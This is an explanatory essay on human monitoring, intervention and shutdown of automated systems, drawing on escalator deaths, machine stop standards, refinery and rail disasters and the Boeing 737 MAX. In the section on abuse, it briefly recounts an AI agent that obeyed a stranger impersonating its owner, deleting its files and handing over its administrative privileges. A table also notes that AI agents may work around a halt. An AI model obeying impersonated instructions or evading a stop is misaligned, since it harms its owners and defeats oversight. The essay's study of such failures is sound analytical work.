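# Human oversight and shutdown of automated systems: how these functions are neglected, abused or reserved to a few

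## What monitoring, intervention and shutdown functions are for

Human oversight of an automated process means watching actions that machines or software carry out without a person deciding each step, and changing or halting them when something goes wrong. Factories, railways, stock exchanges, public offices and AI services all depend on it. The stop function, popularly called a "kill switch", is the means of halting the process and may be a button, an automatic trip, a permission that someone revokes, or an order. Having a stop function is not enough, as an escalator accident near Boston showed in 2026.

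Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, lost his footing near the bottom of a down escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The moving steps caught his clothing and pulled it tight around his neck. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about twelve people walked past before someone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. An employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Braddish, in *Escalator accident*, quotes the authority's reminder that anyone may press the red STOP button at the top and bottom of each escalator.

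The law professor Oren Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that two riders briefly tried to help McCluskey by pulling at him, then moved on, and that nobody reached for the button. It is unclear why. The riders may not have noticed it or known that they had the right to press it, or each may have expected someone else to act. Indifference is a weak explanation. Perez cites a study of camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine in ten public conflicts, though a fight is easier to recognise than a man lying still at the foot of an escalator.

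Other escalators were stopped sooner. At Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington, a passenger with a pushcart fell backwards, and the station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later, according to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026). City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a person whose loose clothing caught in the step combs and who was unhurt after passers-by pressed the emergency stop. In an earlier accident at Harvard station, reported in Hill's *Woman Falls Down Subway Escalator*, a woman had a seizure and fell, and the machinery caught her clothes. The escalator's automatic shut-off stopped it when it jammed, but she was still seriously injured.

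### Why automated processes fail when circumstances change

An automated process responds to the conditions its designers chose to measure, under rules based on their assumptions about everything else. An escalator motor under an ordinary load, for example, turns the same way whether the last rider has stepped off or is lying at the bottom. The Harvard shut-off worked because someone had foreseen jams and fitted a mechanism that reacts to them. The Davis escalator kept running with a man's clothing caught in its steps, so either the condition that would have tripped its automatic protection never arose or the protection failed to detect it.

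The same thing can happen without an accident or a broken part. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt from a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The machines all work, but the program doesn't account for changes in the market.

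Wiener warned about any machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". He argued that if a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the facts to intervene before it finishes, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He also saw that people need information as well as a working switch. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but send no signals about the body's position, so the patient falls over. Similarly, a factory owner with a good off switch but no sales figures lacks the information to decide when to use it.

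The owner could have prevented this by giving the factory a better purpose, such as making only what sells. But the new program would depend on accurate sales data, on customers paying, and on orders following last year's pattern. Each addition to the program handles one change that somebody foresaw, so a person still needs to be able to intervene when something unforeseen happens.

In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid wrote that the person overseeing an automated system needs enough time to understand what it is about to do, knowledge of its limits and of the surroundings it acts in, and the skill to intervene. He added that the knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system itself. Otherwise the person ends up clicking "OK" at whatever the system proposes. Even a well-informed person may fall into automation bias,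 the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

McDermid argued that when people lack the time, knowledge or skill to control a running system, they have to exercise control when deciding whether to start it. Its builders then need good reason to be confident that it will switch itself off, as stock exchanges' computers do when they suspend trading in a share whose price leaves a set range. If switching off would be dangerous, they need the same confidence that the system can keep running until it reaches a state of minimum risk. That may take some tens of seconds for a self-driving car and several days for a ship making for port.

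### Watching, correcting and stopping a factory line

"Oversight", "control" and "override" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A single production line in Wiener's factory, with invented details, can illustrate the differences. A machine forms bottles from molten glass, a conveyor carries them past a camera that rejects any it classifies as cracked, and a packer boxes the rest. One operator stands at the control panel.

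*Monitoring* is observing the process and its surroundings to detect trouble. The operator monitors the furnace temperature and the share of rejected bottles. A clerk who counts unsold pallets in the warehouse is also monitoring, without ever seeing the production line.

*Supervision* is the continuing responsibility for the process, which means deciding what people should watch, who watches it and what counts as trouble, and making sure that someone acts. On this line, the shift manager is the supervisor and has made the operator the overseer, the person assigned to watch the line and intervene when needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes such assignment in its definition of human oversight, under which an organisation has to designate people for oversight and train them. Nobody had given this job to any of the riders at Davis, although they had every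 right to act.

*Intervention* is any human action that changes the running process, such as wiping the camera lens, slowing the conveyor or shutting down the line.

*Override* is an intervention that replaces one decision with another. For example, an operator overrides the machine by putting back a rejected bottle whose "crack" is a smear of grease, and the line keeps running. A machine can also override a person, as when an interlock blocks the operator's start command while a guard is open. Some aircraft flight-control systems can similarly take control from the crew.

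*Stopping* halts the process and should leave it in a safe state, one that causes no new harm. On this line, that means the conveyor and forming machine stop but the furnace stays hot, because glass that hardens inside could ruin it.

In practice, one of these functions can be present without the others. The riders who looked at McCluskey and walked on monitored without intervening. An operator who can override the camera on every bottle may be unable to stop the line, and stopping the line does nothing about the cracked bottles that left on yesterday's truck. Gaube and colleagues are most worried by arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it, since these create an illusion of control.

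Monitoring also happens on different timescales. Gaube and colleagues describe real-time oversight, which catches single outputs before they do harm; systemic oversight, which looks at results over many tasks and leads to redesign or retraining; and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. Real-time oversight would miss the six months of surplus bottles, because each bottle is sound, the temperature is right and the operator at the panel has no reason to intervene. Only someone comparing weeks of output with weeks of orders would find the fault, and that person may work in another building and have no authority over the line.

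### Neglect, abuse and reservation

Oversight can fail because nobody provided for it, because somebody misuses it, or because the wrong people hold it.

Neglect means that the designers left the function out or the organisation let it decay. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of them, no person or mechanism stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, deepfake, fraud and biased risk score cases mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene, while vehicle and robot cases mostly lacked the technical capacity. The 80% figure probably overstates how often dangerous systems run unchecked, because a system that someone halts in time may do no harm and never enter such a database. It also includes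 cases in which no stop was feasible.

Decay in these functions is harder to count. On the bottle line, it might begin when an operator tapes down a guard switch to clear jams faster. This is a bypass, meaning that the process keeps running with the protection off. People's skills also fade when the machine does nearly all the work, which is one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

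Abuse means using these functions for a purpose other than safety. An everyday example is a prankster stopping a crowded escalator. A newer example involves an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on other software or equipment. A stranger changed a display name to match the owner's and gave the agent instructions. As Perez recounts, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to the stranger.

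A function is reserved when so few people hold it that those who see the danger cannot act. US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a refinery to "qualified operators". Under federal law, any other worker who smells gas has only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. They can walk away from the unit but have no stop authority, which is the recognised right to halt a process without first asking someone else.

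Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its escalator stop buttons, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. An emergency stop can indeed injure people standing on the steps, because it takes effect at once, unlike the "glide stop" the authority used for ordinary halts, which slows an escalator to rest within 60 inches. London's railway byelaws leave the button open to everyone but set a fine for activating an emergency system without reasonable cause. Perez points out a weakness in this approach: when everyone present can press the button, it may be impossible to establish later who did.

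After McCluskey's death, Boston's MBTA ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency stop buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator at Davis station caught another rider's clothing. This time the person ahead pressed the emergency stop, and the rider escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. One case cannot show that the campaign worked, since the outcome depends heavily on who is standing nearby.

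The same conflict arises with software. Perez imagines a kitchen in which an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account on the system. An identity check that would have prevented the stranger from instructing the agent would also prevent this child from stopping the oven. A control that can only stop the system avoids some of this difficulty. The stranger's instructions also led the agent to delete files and hand over control. An escalator button can do neither, which is one reason a transit authority can leave it open to everyone.

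### Four questions to ask of any stop

Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice rather than a device. He says anyone designing or judging a stop has to settle four questions: what it can halt (technical affordances), who may order a halt (interruption authority), what evidence a halt requires and how much (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing), such as whether a passenger's word is enough or only an expert's. The answers differ greatly between technologies.

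| | Escalator | Process plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can people halt? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, in stages; an abrupt stop is itself dangerous | A train, with effects on others across the network | Often only a part; the rest may run on, and the system may work around the halt |
| Who may halt it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and can also act themselves | Developer, user organisation and infrastructure operator each control a part, and none controls the whole |
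| On what evidence? | A hazard in plain sight | Thresholds that standards and licences fix in advance | Triggers that rulebooks give for each role | Largely the company's own judgement, on evidence that the system itself may corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Certified experts' and officials' | Passengers' and staff's | Split among developer, user organisation and individual users, with no legal means of combining it |

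A dispute in June 2026 shows what happens when only the first row has an answer. The US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and access returned in stages until 1 July. The halt worked technically, but the two sides disagreed about what evidence could justify it and, above all in Perez's reading, about who should finally decide whether the models were safe. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm.

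At Davis station all four questions had good answers. The button could stop the machine, anyone could press it, the danger was easy to see and no expertise was needed. Stopping the machine still took more than twenty minutes. Perez classes this separately, as a failure of decision, and finds it among professionals too. Airline rules require pilots to break off a landing when the approach becomes unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

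## Designing the stop, the safe state and the restart

Someone has to decide, long before an emergency, what a machine will do when a person presses its stop button, and a poor choice can make pressing the button as dangerous as not pressing it. On the bottle line, the designer chooses whether the conveyor coasts or brakes, which equipment keeps its power, and what has to happen before the bottles move again.

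### Cutting the power or braking first

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors and other moving equipment, which then coast to rest unless a brake stops them. A category 1 stop keeps the power on to slow the machine in a controlled way, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on. A robot arm making a category 2 stop stays on its programmed path, according to *Stop Categories*, a page from the manual of the robot maker Universal Robots. American machine builders use the same three categories under NFPA 79, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains.

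Suppose a heavy drum takes 30 seconds to coast to rest but four seconds when its motor brakes it (both numbers are invented). If the drum has caught someone's sleeve, a category 1 stop is far better. But it relies on the electronics that drive the motor, and if those have failed, cutting the power at once is safer. Category 2 suits ordinary pauses in which a machine has to hold a load or a position. The power stays on, though, and the machine can still move, so an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. *Safety of machinery* (2021), from the Chinese standards body SAC, sets out this limit in wording that follows ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops.

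Under ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), a single human action must be enough to start the emergency stop. The stop function must always be available and override every other operation of the machine, without impairing protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The button is red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should carry no text. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch maker's guide to the standard, explains that a worker who cannot read the text may hesitate.

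ISO also requires a design in which the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A rider at Davis station should not have had to wonder whether a sudden halt would throw other people down the steps. The designer has to account for such effects beforehand, by choosing how hard the machine brakes and what must keep running. On a grinding machine, for example, an electromagnet may hold the metal part in place, and the part could fly off if the emergency stop cut power to the magnet as well as the motor.

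One button normally stops the whole machine, but the designer may give each button a smaller "span of control" where stopping every linked machine would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Someone who stops a bottle conveyor and then reaches into the forming machine linked to it, believing that it has stopped too, is in more danger than before. The standard therefore requires that people can tell, at the button, which machinery it stops. The button on a portable control panel may also do nothing once someone unplugs the panel, so at least one working button has to stay on the machine itself. The designer also has to make an inactive button recognisable, for instance with a cover or a light that goes out, or provide a place to store the panel.

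ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and automatic protection, never a substitute for them. It also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Halting a chemical plant immediately can increase the risk.

### A safe state that lasts

A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and the running process keeps it under control. If operators switch off everything at once in a reactor that produces its own heat, the cooling pumps stop but the reaction continues, and the pressure rises until something breaks. Operators need to cut the feed first, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down, and only then release the pressure and empty the vessel.

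Plants don't rely on operators alone to get this right. Perez describes several protective layers, each of which covers failures that the others may miss. In a simplified reactor with invented pressures, they could work like this:

- At 8 bar an alarm sounds, and the operator cuts the feed.
- At 10 bar an automatic trip closes the feed valve and turns the cooling to full.
- At 12 bar a relief valve opens and sends gas to a place where it can do no harm.
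- If the vessel leaks anyway, a containment wall limits how far the contents spread.

Engineers commonly design the automatic trip so that the plant can run only while the trip circuit has power. A cut cable then shuts the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected.

The layers' failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that, when the pressure rises, the operator fails to respond one time in 10, the trip fails one time in 100 and the relief valve fails one time in 100 (again, invented figures). All three then fail together once in 100,000 times. If the trip's sensor and the relief valve share an inlet pipe, and a blockage disables both one time in 1,000, all three fail together roughly once in 9,000 times. That is about eleven times as often, although the devices themselves are as reliable as before.

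In 2014, operators at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with water in the vent pipes. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Automatic trips can fail too, because attackers can tamper with them. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut down the plant.

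Shutting down can be the most dangerous part of running a plant. On 26 April 2018, a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, was shutting down its fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, for planned maintenance. Such a unit handles air and flammable hydrocarbons in connected vessels, and during a shutdown operators typically keep the two apart with a steam barrier and a continual gas purge. At Superior, air flowed through to the hydrocarbon side and two vessels exploded. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reports in *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) that 36 workers sought medical attention and the city evacuated 2,507 residents. The board notes in its *Final Report into 2018 Husky Superior Refinery Explosion and Asphalt Fire* that essential safeguards in the unit were absent or ineffective.

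Even an idle unit may not be in a safe state. In 2015, the catalytic cracking unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, was in a standby mode called "Safe Park". The company had no operating procedure for this mode, according to CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion*, and the valve that separated air from hydrocarbons in normal operation could not do so in standby. While staff were preparing to isolate equipment for maintenance, a change in pressure let hydrocarbons flow backwards through the unit and ignite. The refinery had also not set safe operating limits or criteria for a full shutdown in advance, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

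On a railway, the safe state depends on where the train is. When a passenger pulls the alarm on a current British carriage at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations the train keeps going, so that the driver can choose to continue to the next platform, where people can get out. This is sensible, but passengers may think the alarm is broken. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. Nobody told them that the driver had received it, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. Passengers who pull an alarm need an immediate sign that it has worked, especially when the train doesn't stop.

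On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, just over seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. Railway rules required that the hand brakes alone be able to hold the train. The engineer set seven and tested them, but left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, which made the hand brakes seem sufficient. The company's rules called for at least nine. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* puts the number needed at between 17 and 26.

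The air brakes depended on a compressor in the one locomotive that was still running. After the engineer left, that locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, in keeping with railway instructions, switched off its electrical breakers. They discussed the train's condition with a traffic controller and a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives, and then everyone went home. With the compressor off, air slowly leaked out of the brakes. The tank cars' automatic brakes should apply when the pressure in their pipe drops, but this leak was too slow to trigger them. Just before one in the morning, the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

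Shutting down a burning engine was reasonable, but it also removed part of what was holding the train. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada identified 18 causes and contributing factors in the accident, including poor training and weak supervision by the regulator. For a designer, the most useful lesson may be to test a safe state by removing everything that could later fail or that someone could switch off, then checking whether the process stays put. A hand brake test with the air brakes released would have done this.

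### Whether a person is fast enough

The people at Nantes had time to act, but many processes leave only seconds. A designer can tell whether a manual stop is feasible by comparing the time until harm with the time needed to prevent it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, harm occurs 10 seconds after a fault begins.

| Step | Manual stop | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
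| Deciding to stop | 6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Actuation, until the machine is harmless | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Total | 11 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Time left before harm | None: 1 second too late | 4.9 seconds |

The manual stop comes too late even if the overseer is attentive and decides correctly, so this stop has to be automatic. A clearer alarm and regular drills might cut the decision time from six seconds to four, and the total to nine. But an overseer who then took two seconds longer than usual would be too late again. The calculation should use the slowest reasonably likely response rather than the average.

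It may also be possible to postpone the harm. Perez points out that a speed limit or a larger gap between trains can give a train enough time to brake, though no rule can shorten the time it needs. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, describes a similar precaution for people who program industrial robots from within the arm's reach, which is that the robot should move at no more than 250 millimetres a second. At that speed, an arm takes four seconds to reach a person one metre away, compared with half a second at two metres a second.

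An automatic trip needs regular testing to make sure it still works. The machine should also keep its manual stop button for unforeseen dangers that develop slowly enough for a person to respond.

### Correcting the process without stopping it

People may be reluctant to press an emergency stop even when they have enough time, because restarting can be slow and expensive. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people therefore tend to let the process run or find unofficial ways around it. Herrmann proposes "intervenability", which means designing a system so that users can make brief corrections and then let it resume.

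Herrmann's main example is the brake assistant in trucks, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake when the driver doesn't want it to. Some drivers switch it off in these situations and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that pauses the assistant for a preset time, after which it turns itself back on and signals that it has done so.

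Interventions can take more effort than pressing a pause button. Herrmann ranks them in six levels by how much planning they demand of the user. With a car that parks itself, a driver might:

1. pause it until a group of children has passed;
2. take over the steering for a while;
3. change a setting, such as the distance at which the car turns away from a tree.

The higher levels include experimenting with settings, changing how the system will behave for a future period, and adjusting several processes that affect each other. The same approach works for decisions about individual cases. In an automated warehouse, a manager could delay one order until a storm has passed while the system continues to handle the others.

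These corrections are meant to be temporary. Someone who turns the knob on an office coffee machine for a stronger cup shouldn't change everybody else's coffee. But if nearly everyone turns it the same way, the standard setting is probably wrong. Likewise, if drivers interrupt the brake assistant at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer should change the assistant. Herrmann therefore wants systems to record interventions.

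The argument is plausible, but Herrmann gives no data on how often people avoid emergency stops, and derives the six levels from theory rather than experiments. OSHA reports that employers and workers often feel pressure to resume operations quickly, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that a pause button would help.

Herrmann's interventions can end automatically, which conflicts with the emergency stop standard ISO 13850, which prohibits a machine from restarting until a person resets it. A timer makes sense for the brake assistant, because the truck is less protected while the assistant is off. With the parking car, a timer could be dangerous if a child were still behind the car when the pause ran out, so the car should wait until someone has checked that the way is clear. It seems best to make the pause and the emergency stop separate controls that nobody could confuse.

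### Who certifies a restart, and on what proof

Under ISO 13850, the machine stays halted until someone deliberately releases the emergency stop where it was activated. Releasing it must only permit a restart, which takes a further command. The instructions must also tell staff to inspect the machine before releasing the button, to find out why someone pressed it.

Ignoring this distinction can injure people. In two reported cases, the designers had let the end of an interruption count as a command to start. The engineer Jeremy Pollard describes the first in Control Design's *How to design emergency stops for machine uptime and operator safety*. A contractor had programmed an underground drilling machine so that the command to run a hydraulic motor stayed on during an emergency stop. When the machine recovered, the motor started by itself and a hose struck the operator. OSHA describes the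 second case, in which a worker cleaned a robot's light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

When several people are working inside a machine, one of them may reset it without knowing where the others are. IDEC notes that the standard does not require any measure to prevent this, and suggests a stop button that takes padlocks. Each worker attaches a lock and keeps the key, so nobody can restart the machine until the last worker has come out.

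Inspecting a single machine is enough if the fault is only in that machine, but a design fault is in every copy, and the people who operate the copies usually can't find or repair it themselves. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case.

### The grounding and return of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in certain steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally, and could do so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected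 it.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots who already flew the older 737 needed no simulator training for the new one. Boeing assumed that a crew facing an MCAS failure would recognise it as a known type of fault, a tail motor running by itself, and respond within about four seconds. If necessary, they could cut the motor's power with two switches. But Boeing had evidence that the four-second assumption was wrong, because one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, as a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020.

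On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. The day before, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and landed safely, but the crew of Flight 610 did not use them. In November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this emergency to the flight manual, but let the fleet keep flying. In December, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem.

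On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. This crew did use the cutout switches. With the motor off, they had to move the tail with a hand wheel, but at the aircraft's high speed the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The electric motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The switches could stop the software, but they left the aircraft in a dangerous position that the crew could not correct by hand.

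China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, and the European regulator and others followed on 12 March. The FAA was the last of the main aviation regulators to act, on 13 March. Its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". Perez emphasises that the FAA acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. But more than four months had passed since the first.

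The FAA's order set no date for the aircraft's return. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after 20 months, and each aircraft still had to meet a list of conditions before flying again:

- New software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes too large, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.
- A working alert warns the crew when the sensors disagree.
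- The airline has to separate certain wires that control the tail, test the sensors, and make a check flight without passengers.
- The flight manual contains revised emergency procedures, and pilots must complete new training, including time in a simulator.

These conditions addressed the sensor, the software and the pilots' lack of information, and did not require the accident investigations to be finished. Perez finds the same approach in the 2013 grounding of the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents. Airlines could resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. This approach lets a fleet return sooner than waiting for a full explanation would, but it relies heavily on whoever judges the repair.

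The decision to return the 737 MAX to service lay first with the FAA, which had approved the original design. The FAA also took back from Boeing the task of certifying each newly built plane. Other regulators made their own decisions. Europe's cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

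## Noticing that circumstances have changed

A stop function is useful only if a person or an automatic device detects that the process needs stopping. The 737 MAX's software could not detect that its sensor was wrong. People monitoring automated processes have a similar difficulty, because they too must judge from a few measurements whether the process still suits the conditions.

### Four ways to monitor a process

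Suppose the bottle factory's supplier starts delivering a different kind of sand. The glass looks the same but is more brittle, and some bottles shatter when customers fill them. Staff might use any of four methods to discover the change, but only one would work quickly.

The simplest way to notice a change is to set a *fixed limit on a measurement*, such as an alarm that sounds when the furnace leaves a set temperature range. Limits are cheap, fast and easy to understand. But the furnace temperature is normal here, so no alarm sounds. A limit covers only what someone chose to measure, and it misses both a slow decline within the permitted range and a dangerous combination of individually acceptable readings.

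Staff can also *check that inputs resemble those the system was built for*. The engineers who trained the camera's software could keep statistics on their photographs and compare new photographs with those statistics. This would catch a change from green to brown glass, but not a change to brittle glass, which looks the same in a photograph. In that case, the relationship between a bottle's appearance and its strength has changed, which specialists call "concept drift".

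Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, reproduced this problem with data from a survey on mental health in the technology industry. They built an artificial version of the data, gradually changed the relationships in it, and tested a classifier on the results. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while checks on the inputs did not reliably detect the change. Because the researchers chose which relationships to change, the experiment shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

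Input checks also react to harmless changes. A new lamp above the conveyor might alter every photograph without making the camera less accurate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing detectors for false alarms of this kind and proposes one designed to resist them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many checks measure how uncertain a model is, or how far an input lies from familiar examples in the model's internal representation, and that neither is the same as being outside what the model was built for. The camera's model can give a low confidence score to an ordinary bottle with a faint scratch and a high one to a kind of object that was not in its training data. Larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

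*Comparing predictions with actual outcomes* measures accuracy directly. Counting how many of the bottles the camera passed later broke would expose the brittle glass, but only after customers had reported the breakages, perhaps weeks later. In the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, this method gave its warning late or never when the true results were delayed. Some outcomes never become known. A bottle that the camera rejects goes back into the furnace, so nobody learns whether it would have held, just as a bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

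The remaining method is *independent measurement of the result that matters*. Every hour, a technician takes a few bottles off the line and squeezes them until they break. The test doesn't depend on the furnace sensor, the camera or the customers, and it reveals the brittle glass the same day. But a small sample can miss a rare fault, and a broken bottle doesn't show what went wrong earlier in production. Someone also has to choose the right result to measure, since the owner of Wiener's factory would not have learned about the unsold stock from a strength test.

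Machine learning systems need several of these methods at once. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that such a system can keep returning valid-looking answers while their quality declines, so the usual software measurements, such as response times and error rates, may look normal. An AI agent can take an unsafe action and still give a correct final answer, so overseers need a record of each step.

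Little is known about how well monitoring works in practice. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, none of which covered an entire system from incoming data to its effects on users. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine tested theirs in live operation.

### Automation that is wrong, strong and silent

An undetected change does most damage when the system has the power to act on its mistake. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, describe three properties that are dangerous in combination:

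- *Wrong* automation has an internal model that doesn't match the actual situation. It does what would be right in different circumstances.
- *Strong* automation has the authority to act without asking anyone.
- *Silent* automation gives people little indication of what it is doing, what it will do next or why.

Dekker and Woods add that such systems are often difficult to direct, so even a person who notices the trouble may struggle to correct it. Their main example is the 737 MAX. They define its automation to include the sensors, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening, and on that definition the system failed badly in the plane's two crashes. Many people claimed after the crashes that "the automation" had not failed, because they counted only the control software.

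Some engineers see each such accident as a basic design error with a known remedy, such as a second sensor on the 737 MAX. Dekker and Woods reply that a system's model will always fail to match the world somewhere, and that similar accidents recur across industries because companies treat them case by case. The two positions are compatible, since a second sensor was plainly worth having and pilots would still have needed a way to recognise and correct failures nobody foresaw. But their argument rests mainly on one pair of accidents, and they do not estimate how often automation fails in this way or how many accidents better supervision would prevent.

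In slides for a seminar in Norway, Woods (2025) applies the same account to AI agents and warns that the consequences of misbehaviour grow as people give more authority to more capable software.

### What the overseer needs to see

According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Silent automation does not provide that information. Research on aircraft cockpits suggests a practical test of whether a display is adequate: the crew can easily tell what the automation is doing now, what it will do next and how it got into its current mode.

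On the bottle line, the operator's screen should therefore show:

- what the line is doing and is about to do, including any change of mode that the control system made by itself;
- each reading next to its limit, with the speed at which it is approaching that limit;
- how old each reading is, and whether the instrument has reached the top of its scale;
- which protections someone has bypassed;
- how confident the camera's software is, if staff have checked that its confidence matches its accuracy, and how far today's bottles differ from those in its training photographs.

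The operator needs to know the speed to work out how much time is left. If the furnace is 20 degrees below its limit and warming by two degrees a minute (invented figures), the operator has ten minutes. A display that read only "Temperature normal" would be accurate until the furnace reached its limit, but it would not help the operator plan.

No one can watch a full screen attentively for a whole shift, so designers add alarms to draw attention to what matters, but these work only if people believe them.

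### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 batches, of which five are faulty. It detects 99% of the faulty batches and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. All the figures in this example are invented.

- True alarms: 5 × 0.99 = 4.95, or about 5.
- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95, or about 100.

Only about one alarm in 21 is real, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99% of faulty batches and 99% of good ones. There are almost 2,000 good batches for every faulty one, so the 1% of good batches it misclassifies produce far more alarms than the faulty ones do.

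If each check takes half an hour, staff spend about 50 hours investigating batches with nothing wrong. They soon learn that most alarms are false. Someone who dismisses every alarm without looking will be right about 95% of the time and will seldom see any bad result. The lesson is reasonable, but acting on it defeats the purpose of the monitor. If staff check a random half of the alarms, they will find only two or three of the five faulty batches.

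One remedy is to raise the threshold, so that the monitor sounds an alarm only on stronger evidence. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 0.1% of good batches but also cuts detection to 80%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | About 5 | 4 |
| False alarms | About 100 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 5% | 29% |
| Faulty batches missed | 1 in every 200,000 batches checked | 1 in every 10,000 batches checked |

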